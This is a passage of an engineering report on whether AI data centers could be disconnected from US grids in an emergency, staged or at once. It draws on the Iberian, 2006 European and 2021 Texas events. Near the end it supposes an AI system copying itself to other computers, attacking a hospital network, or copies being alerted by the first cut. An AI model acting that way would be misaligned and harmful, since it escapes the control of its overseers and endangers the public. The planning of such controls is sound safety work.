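Two engineering papers suggest that many sites could ride through voltage dips better by coordinating equipment they already have. In *Enhancing Data Center Low-Voltage Ride-Through*, Xie, Cui and Wierman (2025) found a wide gap between the dips that manufacturers' standards require equipment to tolerate and those that grid operators want whole sites to survive. They propose closing this gap by using batteries, cooling and computing loads to hold up the voltage inside the building when the voltage outside drops. In their simulations, fairly simple controls helped sites stay connected, even without fast communication between devices.

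Wang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Voltage Ride-Through Controllers for Data Centers*, present software that determines whether a particular data center can comply with a grid rule. It translates the rule into precise logical conditions, combines them with a model of the site's power system, and either produces controls that satisfy the rule or proves that none exist. If none exist, it calculates the smallest change in hardware or workload that would make compliance possible. They tested it on a simulated 200 MW data center and found some cases where compliance was possible and others where it was not.

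Wang and colleagues also compare the Texas rule with Denmark's. The Danish rule allows a site's consumption to fall to zero during a dip of any depth, then allows 5 seconds for it to return to 80%, 20 seconds to reach 90% and 30 seconds to reach 95%. The Texas rule requires 90% within 2 seconds, so a design that complies in Denmark could violate the Texas rule.

The papers disagree about the role of the AI chips. Xie and his co-authors say that hardware controls can reduce a chip's power use within milliseconds, fast enough to help. Wang and colleagues regard software control of computing power as too slow for a voltage dip. Both papers rely on simulations, so neither establishes how a working site would perform. Any proof that controls exist also depends on how accurately the building is modeled.

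### Rules and limits outside Texas

Regulators elsewhere are following Texas. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered PJM to identify gaps in how it evaluates the effects of large loads on reliability. FERC was concerned that PJM's terms of service do not set ride-through requirements or ramp rates, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events* (2026). A ramp rate limits how quickly a site may raise or lower its consumption. This limit could matter even without a fault, for example if an AI company stopped all of its models at once.

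PJM presented a ride-through proposal on September 8, seven weeks after the 3,800 MW loss. David Souder, who directs PJM's system operations, called the situation "unsustainable." PJM wants its requirements to cover existing data centers as well as new ones, with a transition plan for changing settings at the existing sites. That would go further than the Texas rule, and it would address the immediate risk more directly because the sites that dropped off in July are already built.

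Texas RE's *Large Load Development* reports that NERC spent the summer developing new reliability standards and criteria for registering computing loads. Registration would make the owners of large computing sites subject to NERC's standards. In November, NERC and PJM made the FERC filings that Patel reported.

ERCOT's 3,200 MW limit can't be applied directly to another grid. The Eastern Interconnection would have to lose about 8,500 MW of load at once to reach 60.4 Hz with its average frequency response in 2024. With its weakest response that year, losing about 4,100 MW would be enough, only slightly more than Virginia lost in July 2026. Both estimates are extrapolated well beyond past losses and leave out voltage, which depends on local conditions. Setting a safe limit for Northern Virginia would require a local study, such as the worst-case modeling Dominion was still working on in 2025.

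## Past disturbances in which excess voltage or frequency spread

Simulations can estimate how far frequency and voltage would rise after a large loss of load. They are less reliable once power plants begin to disconnect, because nobody knows every plant's protection settings. No loss of data-center load has made power plants disconnect, but two European disturbances have. In April 2025, rising voltage disconnected one power plant after another in Spain until the whole Iberian Peninsula lost power. In November 2006, the continental grid split into three parts. One part had about 10,000 MW more generation than it could use but did not black out.

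### Spain and Portugal, April 28, 2025

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 was Europe's worst in more than 20 years and the first due to overvoltage. According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and Portugal lost 5,900 MW, which was all the load in both countries. Power took 16 hours to return in Spain and 12 in Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the panel's chairs came from two operators that the blackout did not affect.

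On a sunny spring day, solar panels were producing 20.1 of the 36.5 GW being generated in Spain and Portugal, according to slides that EPRI (2025), the US power industry's research institute, prepared for ERCOT. Shortly after noon, power began swinging back and forth between Spain and the rest of Europe. Operators damped the swings by switching in extra lines and cutting exports to France. Both steps left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage on Spain's main network, normally 400 kV.

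The swings had first lowered the voltage, and operators had disconnected some of the reactors that absorb reactive power. Operators could reconnect these reactors only by hand. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) shows that about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in service at 12:32, when the voltage began its final rise.

The table combines the panel's times and losses with voltage readings from ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) and Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025).

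| Time | Event | Generation lost (MW) | Voltage on the 400 kV network (kV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Small wind and solar plants disconnect | 208 to 525 | Below 420 at the start |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects several plants | 355 | 418 before, 424 after |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect | 727 | 430 to 435 |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | At least 928 | Above 435 |
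| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and automatic switches cut load | More plants disconnect | Rising |
| 12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to France open | More plants disconnect | Rising |
| 12:33:24 | The grid collapses | All | Above 480 at one substation a second earlier |

The generation loss in the first minute is uncertain because 317 MW of it appeared only as extra demand on local networks. Rooftop solar panels may have switched off, or people may have been using more electricity, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025).

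The Granada transformer disconnected while voltage on the 400 kV network was well below Spain's upper limit of 435 kV. The excess voltage was on the transformer's 220 kV side, where the plants connect. Such transformers have tap changers, which adjust the ratio between the two voltages in slow steps. Red Eléctrica infers that the taps were still set for the low voltage of a few minutes earlier. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) also notes that voltage in places rose by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds, which may have been too fast for the tap changers to follow.

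### Why too much voltage ended in too little power

At 12:32 a growing surplus of reactive power was raising the voltage in Spain, while the frequency stayed normal because the supply of active power matched demand. Each plant that disconnected increased the reactive surplus and reduced the supply of active power.

For example, the plants behind the Granada transformer were supplying 355 MW and absorbing 165 MVAr when they disconnected. The grid lost that supply and had to absorb the extra reactive power elsewhere. The lines that had carried the plants' output were also more lightly loaded, so they produced more reactive power. The voltage nearby rose by about 6 kV, which brought other plants closer to disconnecting.

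The connection with France covered the growing shortage for a while, so the frequency changed little until about six seconds before the collapse. Spain was exporting about 1,500 MW to France at 12:32:00, according to Red Eléctrica. Exports fell to almost nothing after the Granada trip, and by 12:33:19 Spain was importing 3,807 MW. The link could not keep the two grids synchronized at that level, and Iberian generators began to slip out of step with the rest of Europe.

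The automatic defenses against a power shortage then probably made the voltage problem worse. As frequency fell through 49.5 and 49.3 Hz (European grids run at 50), switches disconnected about 2,590 MW of pumps at pumped-storage plants. Starting at 49 Hz, they also disconnected customers, including about 1,400 MW of large users on the transmission network. Cutting load is the standard remedy for low frequency, but it also reduces the power flowing through the lines, which raises voltage. Red Eléctrica reports that the load cuts spread the high voltage from the south of Spain to the north.

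The pumps and large users add up to almost 4,000 MW, slightly more than Virginia lost in July 2026. Spain is therefore one example of a grid suddenly losing that much load when its voltage was already out of control. It is unclear how much difference the loss made. The Spanish government's investigation found only that cutting load may have added to the voltage rise, according to the energy news site Enlit. Red Eléctrica believes the grid could not have been saved by then because so many power plants had already disconnected.

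The parties disagree about who was responsible. Red Eléctrica emphasizes power plants that absorbed too little reactive power or disconnected too early. EPRI's review, which the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, emphasizes the grid's shortage of automatic voltage control. Each account favors the interests of its sponsor, but ENTSO-E supports parts of both. The causes it lists include slow manual switching, conventional plants that fell short of their obligations, and protection settings that did not meet the rules.

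### A surplus of 10,000 MW in 2006

On the evening of November 4, 2006, the German operator E.ON Netz switched off a power line so that a cruise ship could sail down the river Ems. Power shifted to other lines, and one of them came close to its limit. At 22:10, operators tried to relieve it by changing the connections at a substation. The *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* from UCTE, ENTSO-E's predecessor, shows that the change increased the load on the line instead. The line disconnected, others overloaded, and about 15 seconds later the grid had split into three parts.

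The western part was suddenly about 9,000 MW short of power. Its frequency fell to 49 Hz, another 10,900 MW of generation disconnected, and automatic switches cut off about 17,000 MW of load. More than 15 million households lost power.

The northeastern part, which included Poland, the Czech Republic and much of Germany, had too much power instead. Its plants had been generating 62,300 MW and exporting a large share of it. When the lines to the west and south opened, the area was left with a surplus of more than 10,000 MW, or about 17% of its generation. The effect on the generators was much the same as losing 10,000 MW of load.

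Frequency jumped to about 51.4 Hz, equivalent to 61.7 Hz on a North American grid. Regular frequency response could cover only about 700 MW of the surplus, but about 6,200 MW of wind power in northern Germany and Austria also disconnected, and frequency dropped to about 50.3 Hz.

Without these wind farm disconnections, frequency would probably have passed 51.5 Hz, only 0.1 Hz above the actual peak. European rules expected large plants to stay connected up to that level, and beyond it they might have disconnected in unpredictable numbers. The wind farms could not have turned the surplus into a shortage by themselves, because the area's total wind output was only 8,600 MW. In a grid that gets most of its power from wind and solar, such disconnections could cause a shortage if many plants share the same setting.

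Within minutes, the wind farms began to reconnect automatically, without instruction from grid operators. Frequency crept up again from 22:13 and reached 50.45 Hz at 22:28. Operators ordered other plants to cut output or shut down, and started pumps at pumped-storage plants to use the excess power. Many conventional plants in eastern Germany could not help because the night was windy and they were already running near their minimum output.

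Plants in Poland and the Czech Republic made most of the cuts, so power from the German wind farms flowed east to replace their output. One Czech line reached 140% of its limit, and operators had to switch off an overloaded Polish transformer by hand. The frequency was tolerable by then, but the eastward flow was still a threat, and UCTE judged that the grid was in real danger of splitting again.

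To relieve the lines, operators raised generation in southwestern Poland and lowered it in eastern Germany, which gave them a few more minutes. They also kept trying to reconnect the northeastern and western parts. Several lines opened again within seconds of closing, but at 22:47 a shorter one stayed closed. Six minutes later, 13 lines linked the two parts, and the surplus could flow west again. Conditions returned to normal throughout Europe in less than two hours.

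### From surplus to blackout, step by step

The two events suggest how a loss of data-center load could lead to a blackout.

| Step | In Europe | After a data-center loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lines lighten and voltage rises, or frequency rises because of surplus power | Voltage in Spain, frequency in 2006 | Seen, up to 1.07 per unit and 60.092 Hz |
| 2. High voltage disconnects more load | Railway transformers in Spain, over an hour before the blackout | Probably seen in July 2026 |
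| 3. High voltage or frequency disconnects many generators | Spain and 2006 | Not seen |
| 4. Voltage rises further because those generators no longer absorb reactive power, and more disconnect | Spain | Not seen |
| 5. Lost generation exceeds the surplus, and frequency falls below normal | Spain, which had no surplus to begin with | Not seen |
| 6. Automatic load cuts raise the voltage again | Spain | Not seen |
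| 7. The area falls out of step with its neighbors and collapses | Spain | Not seen |

The second wave in Virginia in July 2026 was a small cascade, but it involved only customers. NERC did not mention any power plant disconnecting after the July 2024 loss, and PJM reported no significant effects on reliability in 2026. The closest example of step 3 is from December 2022, when two Texas plants lost 112 MW, but little of the load lost in that event was computing.

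Losing data-center load also leaves surplus generation, so more generation must be lost before supply falls short of demand. In Spain, generation losses reduced supply below demand from the start. After the July 2026 load loss, the grid would have had to lose about 3,800 MW of generation just to bring supply back into line with demand. In one NERC scenario, losing 6,800 MW of generation lowers the Eastern Interconnection's frequency to 59.735 Hz. Producing the same dip after the July 2026 loss would have required losing roughly 10,600 MW.

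This cushion doesn't last, because operators respond to a surplus by ordering plants to produce less, and the data centers eventually return. It also doesn't help with voltage, so generators near the lost load could still disconnect one after another even when the interconnection as a whole had plenty of power.

### Differences that make a repeat less likely

Spain allowed up to 435 kV (1.0875 per unit) in normal operation, whereas most of Europe stops at 420 kV (1.05 per unit). Spanish plants only had to withstand 440 kV for an hour, so they could be permitted to disconnect at a voltage as little as 5 kV above the normal limit. The substations that PJM charted in July 2026 peaked at 1.06 per unit after 3,800 MW of load dropped, a voltage within Spain's normal range. Voltage closer to the data centers may have been higher.

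Most of Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output rather than in response to voltage, so they absorbed less whenever they produced less. EPRI says nearly all other grids with a lot of wind and solar gave up this practice ten to twenty years ago. By contrast, power plants near Virginia's data centers absorbed several hundred MVAr of surplus reactive power in July 2026.

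The Spanish grid was also in poor condition before the first plant disconnected. Fewer voltage-controlling power plants were scheduled than on any other day of 2025, and operators had made more than a hundred manual switching changes that morning. A data center could disconnect on a day like that, but the grid is in better condition on most days.

Iberia separated from the European grid more easily because it sits at the grid's edge and has few lines to France. Northern Virginia, by contrast, is surrounded by the rest of the Eastern Interconnection. Texas is more like Iberia but even more isolated, since it has no alternating-current lines to neighboring grids that could make up a sudden shortage.

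For frequency alone, the 2006 event is reassuring because the northeastern area survived a surplus equal to 17% of its generation. By comparison, the largest loss that ERCOT simulated for May 2026, 5,957 MW, would be about 12% of demand in the Texas grid's lowest-inertia hour of 2025, and the Virginia loss of July 2026 was only about 0.5% of the Eastern Interconnection's peak load. The European area's frequency also rose much further above its normal 50 Hz than ERCOT's simulation ceiling of 60.4 Hz is above the Texas grid's normal 60 Hz. However, the European area might not have survived without the help of the wind farms.

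### What carries over from Spain

The Spanish collapse was too fast for the remedies that worked in Virginia. The blackout came 27 seconds after the Granada trip. Dominion's operators switched in their second reactor within four minutes in July 2026, which would have been far too late if power plants had started to disconnect. According to a passage of ENTSO-E's final report reproduced by the blog Gruizlegal (2026), Spain's voltage was above 1.1 per unit for only 16 seconds. That was too short to count as a voltage violation under ENTSO-E's classification, which requires more than 30 seconds.

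Voltage in Spain climbed for most of a minute before the Granada transformer disconnected. A loss of load would initially give equipment even less time to respond. When a gigawatt of data centers switches to backup power, voltage jumps in a fraction of a second, too fast for tap changers to adjust. Any power plant whose own network is already running at high voltage would immediately be exposed to overvoltage.

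Nobody can be sure which plants would disconnect, either. Red Eléctrica identified several that disconnected at voltages they were legally required to withstand. It has an interest in blaming the plants, but ENTSO-E also found that many protection settings broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. Virginia's power plants stayed connected at 1.07 per unit, but that is weak evidence that they would stay connected at 1.09, particularly if some of their settings are wrong.

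High inertia would not necessarily help against a voltage cascade. According to EPRI's 2025 slides, Spain had plenty of inertia because many conventional plants were running at minimum output. Red Eléctrica says more inertia would only have slowed the fall in frequency a little. ERCOT's inertia minimum of 100,000 MW·s therefore offers little protection against such a cascade. The number of plants near the data centers that can absorb reactive power matters more.

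In both Spain in 2025 and eastern Germany in 2006, wind or solar power was also abundant, and conventional plants were running close to their minimum, with little room to cut output. The July losses in Virginia did not test a grid under those conditions. Conditions in Texas on a mild, sunny spring morning are closer to those in Spain, though Texas has many more batteries.

In April 2026, Balkan Green Energy News reported that ENTSO-E had also traced a blackout in North Macedonia to overvoltage. Such blackouts may be more common than they seemed in 2025.

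If a data-center loss set off such a cascade, the outage might still be regional. In April 2025, France lost only about 7 MW of load and one nuclear plant because protective equipment opened the lines across the Pyrenees in time. Northern Virginia has no comparable boundary where the grid would naturally separate, so it is harder to predict where a cascade there would stop.

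## Whether an ordered halt would have to be staged

Faults caused every accidental loss of more than a gigawatt that Virginia and Texas have recorded since 2022. An ordered disconnection would start with a decision, so operators could know its size and time in advance, and no voltage dip would disturb other customers. But an order could cover far more load than any fault has removed, and breakers could open at many sites at once.

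### What advance notice changes

Without voltage dips, the counters that kept most of the load off the grid in July 2024 would not trigger. The utility could also check its meters just before opening each breaker to see how much load was behind it.

Operators can use the warning to change which plants are running, so that more of the supply comes from plants able to drop quickly. They can't just turn plants down early, because cutting 3,000 MW of generation ten minutes before 3,000 MW of data centers disconnect would leave the grid 3,000 MW short for those ten minutes. Batteries are well suited to dropping quickly, since a battery supplying 100 MW can switch to charging at 100 MW, which removes 200 MW of surplus. In principle, 3,000 MW of batteries in Texas could offset the loss of 6,000 MW of load if they started out discharging at full power and had room to charge.

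India's grid operator, POSOCO, used hydropower in much the same way on April 5, 2020, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi had asked the country to turn off its lights for nine minutes at 9 p.m. POSOCO's *Preliminary Report on Pan India Lights Switch Off Event* (2020) gives the expected drop in demand as 12,000 to 14,000 MW. The operator sent instructions to control centers in every state and rehearsed with the hydropower plants the night before and again that morning.

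Jog (2020) reported in *9 Baje 9 Minute* that demand fell by 31,089 MW between 8:45 and 9:10 p.m. That was about 27% of what India had been using and more than twice the forecast, probably because many households turned off more than their lights. Operators had raised hydropower to its maximum beforehand and then cut it from 25,559 MW to 8,016 MW, according to the International Hydropower Association. That cut covered more than half of the drop in demand. Frequency stayed between 49.707 and 50.259 Hz, equivalent to 59.65 and 60.31 Hz on a North American grid. The lowest reading came at 9:08, when demand was close to its minimum, so by then operators had cut slightly too much generation.

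A grid can therefore lose a quarter of its demand safely if its operators have two days to prepare, plenty of hydropower and 25 minutes for the drop. In an AI emergency, they might have none of these. Meters would make the ordered part of a data-center cut easier to predict than the behavior of Indian households, but a utility can't use them to predict how other sites will react.

A utility can open many breakers at once, so an ordered cut could also be more abrupt than the July 2026 loss, which took at least half a minute.

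### Three ways to drop the load

A company can stop its AI jobs with software commands. If the commands work, the chips fall from nearly full power to nearly idle within a second or so, and the cooling equipment slows down over the following minutes.

The grid already absorbs smaller drops like this all day. During training, thousands of chips repeatedly calculate at high power and then pause together to exchange results. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates the resulting swing at 66.7 MW for a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, by scaling up measurements of a single type of server. At 667 watts per chip, about 4.8 million H100s would have to stop together to remove 3,200 MW.

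NERC has warned of larger swings. A large data center's demand may fall by 300 MW within moments when one phase of training ends, then climb back just as suddenly, according to E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) puts the rate of change at tens to hundreds of megawatts per second when chips start a job together, save their progress or recover from a fault. At 200 MW per second, demand would drop by a gigawatt in five seconds.

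These figures come from pauses and restarts in normal work, not from deliberately halting an entire campus. A full halt should begin like a pause, because the chips' power draw would fall to about the same idle level. But the load would stay down, and a company stopping its models everywhere would remove load at many sites at once.

Software also offers the gentlest way to stop. *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* (Dhakal, Chamana and colleagues, 2026) notes that limits on chip power, job scheduling and batteries in the server racks can all soften a site's changes in demand. Some utilities already require sites to soften these changes. *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2025) compared the rules of seven utilities and grid operators and found one numerical cap on how fast demand may change, Southern Company's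 20 MW per minute in normal operation. A 1,000 MW campus that kept to this cap would take 50 minutes to shut down. California's grid operator, CAISO, also included ramp limits in its *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (2026). Such limits would need an exception for emergencies, or a company could be ordered to stop immediately while still being required to ramp down slowly.

In a backup transfer, the grid loses the load within a fraction of a second, but computing continues. PJM already has a procedure for ordering these transfers. During a heat wave, on the evening of July 2, 2026, it warned large customers in the areas around Baltimore, Washington and Northern Virginia that they might have to be ready to switch to their generators within 15 minutes. ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional bodies, reports that PJM never gave the final order during the heat wave.

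An ordered transfer to backup power could still help with a halt, because stopping a campus's computers no longer affects the grid once the campus runs on its own generators. If the owners cooperated, officials could transfer sites one at a time and then stop all the computers at the same moment. But the AI system would keep running during the transfers, and afterwards the utility could no longer stop it.

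Opening the utility's breaker cuts grid power to everything on that connection within a few hundredths of a second, including the cooling and any unrelated customers' servers. This may not require a crew on site in Texas, where ERCOT requires remotely operable switches at every large load's connection, according to Zahedi and his co-authors. Computing stops at once only at sites without working backup power, such as most cryptocurrency mines. At other sites, someone would also have to shut off power inside the building, downstream of the batteries.

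| Method | How quickly the grid loses the load | What stays on the grid | Does computing stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping jobs in software | Seconds, or longer if the company ramps down | Idle servers and some cooling | Yes, if the commands work |
| Backup transfer | A fraction of a second | Anything without backup | No |
| Opening the utility's breaker | A fraction of a second | Nothing on that connection | Only where no backup is working |

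### The argument for staging

The case for a staged halt rests on five premises:

1. A halt could remove more load at once than an interconnection can safely lose.
2. Beyond that amount, power plants may disconnect and cause a blackout.
3. High voltage may push other sites off the grid, so the actual loss may be larger than the ordered one.
4. Pauses between steps give operators time to restore the balance.
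5. Waiting does less harm than the added risk of a blackout.

Whether a halt would be too large to carry out all at once depends on where the data centers are. Huang explains that ERCOT has set 3,200 MW as the most load Texas can safely lose at once. The largest AI campus in the country draws only about a third of that, so disconnecting a single site would not need to be staged to protect frequency. The Eastern Interconnection absorbed an unplanned loss of 3,800 MW in July 2026. A halt would need staging to protect frequency only if it were concentrated in Texas or larger than anything the East has yet experienced.

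A government could also cut load in all three interconnections at once, because each grid would have to absorb only its own share. Their frequencies are independent, and the converter links into Texas can carry only slightly more than 1,000 MW.

An unstaged halt that exceeded ERCOT's limit might not cause a blackout. ERCOT based the limit on an unusually difficult night, and with notice, operators could prepare the grid to absorb a larger loss than it assumed. But only an extreme emergency could justify deliberately exceeding the limit on the chance that it is too cautious.

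The evidence for extra losses is mainly the second wave of July 2026, which PJM attributed to high voltage. Voltage dips, which an ordered halt would not involve, may have contributed. Operators could also lower the voltage before a halt. Still, the second wave is a good reason to leave a margin, because a utility can't count on neighboring sites to stay connected.

Proposed rules should shrink that margin. PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) would require sites to keep drawing their normal power indefinitely at up to 1.10 per unit, and for one second between 1.10 and 1.20. Above 1.20, they could disconnect immediately. Existing sites would have until at least November 2027 to comply.

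The pauses help only if operators can do something useful during them. A power plant at its minimum output can't go lower, but its owner can shut it down entirely, which may take longer than a few minutes. Operators can also cut wind and solar output and switch capacitors. Restoring balance took nine minutes in PJM's region in July 2026 and about twelve and a half in Texas in December 2022.

### Six gigawatts in one grid or three

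Suppose a government orders 6,000 MW of data centers off the grid. The following figures are illustrative arithmetic and don't come from a simulation.

If all 6,000 MW is in Texas and disconnects at once, the loss exceeds ERCOT's limit by 2,800 MW. With the grid's average response in 2025, the frequency would peak at about 60.58 Hz, above the 60.4 Hz ceiling in ERCOT's simulations. With the weaker response of December 2022, it would reach about 60.91 Hz.

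If the same total is split into 3,000 MW in the East, 2,000 MW in Texas and 1,000 MW in the West, no single loss exceeds 3,200 MW. Frequency would peak at about 60.19 Hz in Texas and 60.14 Hz in the East. ERCOT's limit doesn't apply to the other two grids, but the Eastern share is smaller than the loss in July 2026, and the Western share is about the output of one large reactor. Based on frequency alone, all three cuts could happen at the same time.

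Staging would therefore matter mainly if the load were all in Texas. The table divides the 6,000 MW into equal steps ten minutes apart and assumes the frequency returns to 60 Hz between steps. The fourth column adds a second wave of 0.37 MW for every megawatt ordered off, the same proportion as in Virginia.

| Steps | Time from first to last | Ordered loss per step (MW) | With a second wave (MW) | Peak without a second wave (Hz) |
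|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 6,000 | 8,220 | 60.58 |
| 2 | 10 minutes | 3,000 | 4,110 | 60.29 |
| 3 | 20 minutes | 2,000 | 2,740 | 60.19 |
| 6 | 50 minutes | 1,000 | 1,370 | 60.10 |

Two steps would be enough if nobody else disconnected, but a second wave like Virginia's would push each step over the limit. With three steps, each would stay below the limit even with that second wave. The largest ordered step that leaves room for such a wave is about 2,300 MW. Six steps would provide a much wider margin but take half an hour longer.

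The steps could also come much faster, since automatic controls stop a rise in frequency within seconds. Six 1,000 MW steps 30 seconds apart would take two and a half minutes. The small rises would accumulate, but the frequency would peak at only about 60.33 Hz, assuming the average response of 2025.

This faster version depends heavily on the state of the grid. With the weakest response NERC measured in Texas in 2024, the same sequence would reach about 60.78 Hz. The load would still drop by 6,000 MW within a few minutes, so ERCOT might treat it as one loss. The steps could also set off the disturbance counters at neighboring data centers. PJM's draft would ban sites from disconnecting solely because of a certain number of voltage dips or rises, which suggests that some counters register both. Such a counter could register three steps within a minute at the same cluster as the start of an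 outage.

### Why voltage may call for smaller steps

A loss of load can raise the voltage too far around one substation even when it doesn't harm the frequency of the whole interconnection. *From Barrier to Bridge* describes AI campuses that concentrate hundreds of megawatts, or even several gigawatts, at a single substation.

Advance notice gives operators only limited help with voltage, because they can't remove all the capacitors before the load leaves. The line in the earlier example carries 1,800 MW to a group of data centers and has 300 MVAr of capacitors to make up for the reactive power it absorbs. Each 100 MVAr of imbalance shifts the voltage by about 1%. Removing all the capacitors first would lower the voltage by about 3% while the data centers were still running. Leaving them all in place and disconnecting 1,350 MW at once would raise it by about 3.75%. According to Zahedi and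 his co-authors, Dominion's connection rules limit sudden voltage changes at a large customer's connection to 3%.

The operators could instead alternate between capacitors and load, in three cuts of 450 MW:

| Action | Change in reactive balance (MVAr) | Voltage compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 90 MVAr of capacitors | −90 | 0.9% below |
| Disconnect 450 MW | +175 | 0.85% above |
| Remove 147 MVAr of capacitors | −147 | 0.62% below |
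| Disconnect 450 MW | +125 | 0.63% above |
| Remove the last 63 MVAr | −63 | Normal |
| Disconnect 450 MW | +75 | 0.75% above |

The voltage stays within 1% of normal throughout, and a reactor or a nearby power plant can absorb the last 75 MVAr. Real capacitor banks come in fixed sizes, so the match would be less exact, and the voltage swings would be larger in a weaker part of the grid.

A utility can follow a sequence like this only if it can disconnect a campus in parts. If one breaker feeds the whole site, the utility has to disconnect the entire campus at once, unless the owner turns off one building at a time. The Texas rule that no single failure may cut off more than 1,000 MW should help, because it forces developers of larger campuses to divide their supply.

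If several campuses had to be disconnected, operators could also alternate between regions, disconnecting one in North Texas, then one near Houston, then one in West Texas. Each area would then have time to adjust its voltage while the cuts continued elsewhere.

### The Texas load shedding of February 2021

Texas has disconnected gigawatts of load by order before, and it did so in steps. ERCOT began ordering utilities to cut off customers in the early hours of February 15, 2021, because power plants were failing in a severe cold spell faster than operators could replace their output. NERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Report*, written with FERC, gives the sequence.

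| Time (a.m.) | Load ordered off (MW) | Running total (MW) | Frequency at the time (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 59.944 |
| 1:45 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 59.820 |
| 1:50 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 59.496 |
| 1:55 | 3,500 | 8,500 | 59.306 |
| 2:00 | 2,000 | 10,500 | Rising toward 60 |

The load shedding later reached 20,000 MW. FERC calls it the largest manually controlled load shedding in US history.

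The utilities needed time to carry out the orders, so demand fell steeply but not all at once, even though the order at 1:55 was for 3,500 MW. Demand went from 61,583 MW at 1:55 to 54,775 MW at 2:09, an average of roughly 490 MW per minute. The last 5,500 MW of cuts was still taking effect when the frequency passed 60 Hz at 2:02, and the frequency overshot to 60.094 Hz at 2:09. By 2:30 ERCOT had told the utilities to reconnect 1,500 MW.

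In an AI halt, a delay like this could cause operators to remove more load at once than they intended if they order the next step before the previous one has fully taken effect. They would need to confirm that the load has dropped before giving the next order.

The timing in 2021 is another reason to avoid a rigid timetable. When the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz, timers started at power plants totaling about 17,000 MW, which would have disconnected after nine minutes. The frequency stayed below that level for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. If operators had waited ten minutes between steps, they might have lost the entire grid. Operators could likewise pace a halt by frequency and voltage, moving faster when both were steady and pausing when either was not.

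The comparison is only partial. Texas was short of power that night, so every cut moved the frequency back toward 60 Hz, whereas each step of an AI halt would move it further away. The cuts were also spread across neighborhoods throughout the state, so they didn't remove a gigawatt from one substation. And the grid had between 254,000 and 349,000 MW·s of inertia during the emergency, at least twice its lowest level in 2025. The event shows that operators can disconnect gigawatts within minutes by telephone and computer, but it is weak evidence of how much surplus power the grid can withstand.

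The Eastern Interconnection has a smaller example from the same storm. On February 16, the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, was also short of power and cut 2,718 MW of load in two equal steps 33 minutes apart.

Most of the natural gas facilities that investigators surveyed in Texas were not on the utilities' lists of critical customers, so some lost power, which contributed to the fuel shortage at power plants. A halt could cause a similar problem, so officials ordering data centers off would need to know whether hospitals, telephone networks or the grid operators themselves depended on servers there.

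The 2021 cuts also used up circuits that Texas held in reserve for automatic load shedding, its last defense against a falling frequency. Data centers can take part in automatic shedding, and Dominion requires its large customers to do so. After a halt, the grid could no longer shed those sites if a power plant failed, so operators would have to find other load to replace them.

### How much delay is acceptable

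Fifty minutes could be a long time if an AI system were copying itself to other computers or attacking a hospital network. The delay from staging would matter most at sites without backup power, or where someone has already disabled it, because an immediate cut would stop the computers there. Where backup power works, the system would run on for hours or days whether or not the cut was staged.

Officials could reduce the harm from waiting by cutting the sites' internet connections first. Network equipment uses little power, so disconnecting every site at once would barely affect the grid. The AI system might keep computing inside a campus, but it would have much more trouble acting on the outside world. This might fail if a site had a connection that officials didn't know about.

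The order of the steps also matters. In the six-step example, the average campus runs for another 25 minutes after the first cut, but the campus in the first step is disconnected immediately. If investigators know which site hosts the dangerous system, they can disconnect that site first and the rest gradually, or leave the rest running. Staging is a worse choice if copies are running at all six sites, because the first cut could alert the other copies. Stopping jobs in software or isolating every site from the internet at the same moment would then be safer than staged power cuts alone.

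A blackout would also make the emergency harder to manage. Homes and traffic lights would lose power, while data centers with fuel for their generators kept running. Telephone networks and government offices would have to rely on backup generators just when officials needed to coordinate a response.

The two risks can be roughly compared in dollars. NERC's report on the 2021 storm cites an estimate that the outages cost the Texas economy $80 billion to $130 billion. If cutting 6,000 MW at once added a 10% chance of a blackout that costly, the expected cost would be $8 billion to $13 billion, or $160 million to $260 million for each minute of a 50-minute delay. Staging would be worthwhile if the AI system was likely to do less harm than that in each minute it kept running. If three steps over 20 minutes avoided the same risk, the threshold would rise to between $400 million and $650 million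 per minute.

The 10% chance of a blackout is an assumption, since nobody knows the real probability. At 1%, the thresholds would be ten times lower. The 2021 outages lasted for days in freezing weather, so a blackout on a mild day might cost much less. The calculation doesn't apply if the AI system threatens something that money can't replace. An official who believed that thousands of lives depended on the next ten minutes could reasonably accept a serious risk to the grid. That belief would be hard to check in time, which is one reason to decide on the steps before an emergency.

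Much of that preparation would be ordinary engineering. For each large campus, a utility could record which breakers feed it, how much load each carries, which capacitors to disconnect and how much load can be dropped at once without disturbing local voltage too much. Grid operators could update the safe total for a single step in their region every few minutes as wind, sunshine and demand changed. They might be able to disconnect several campuses at once on a summer afternoon in the East, but need three or more steps on a mild spring night in Texas.

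### Bringing the load back

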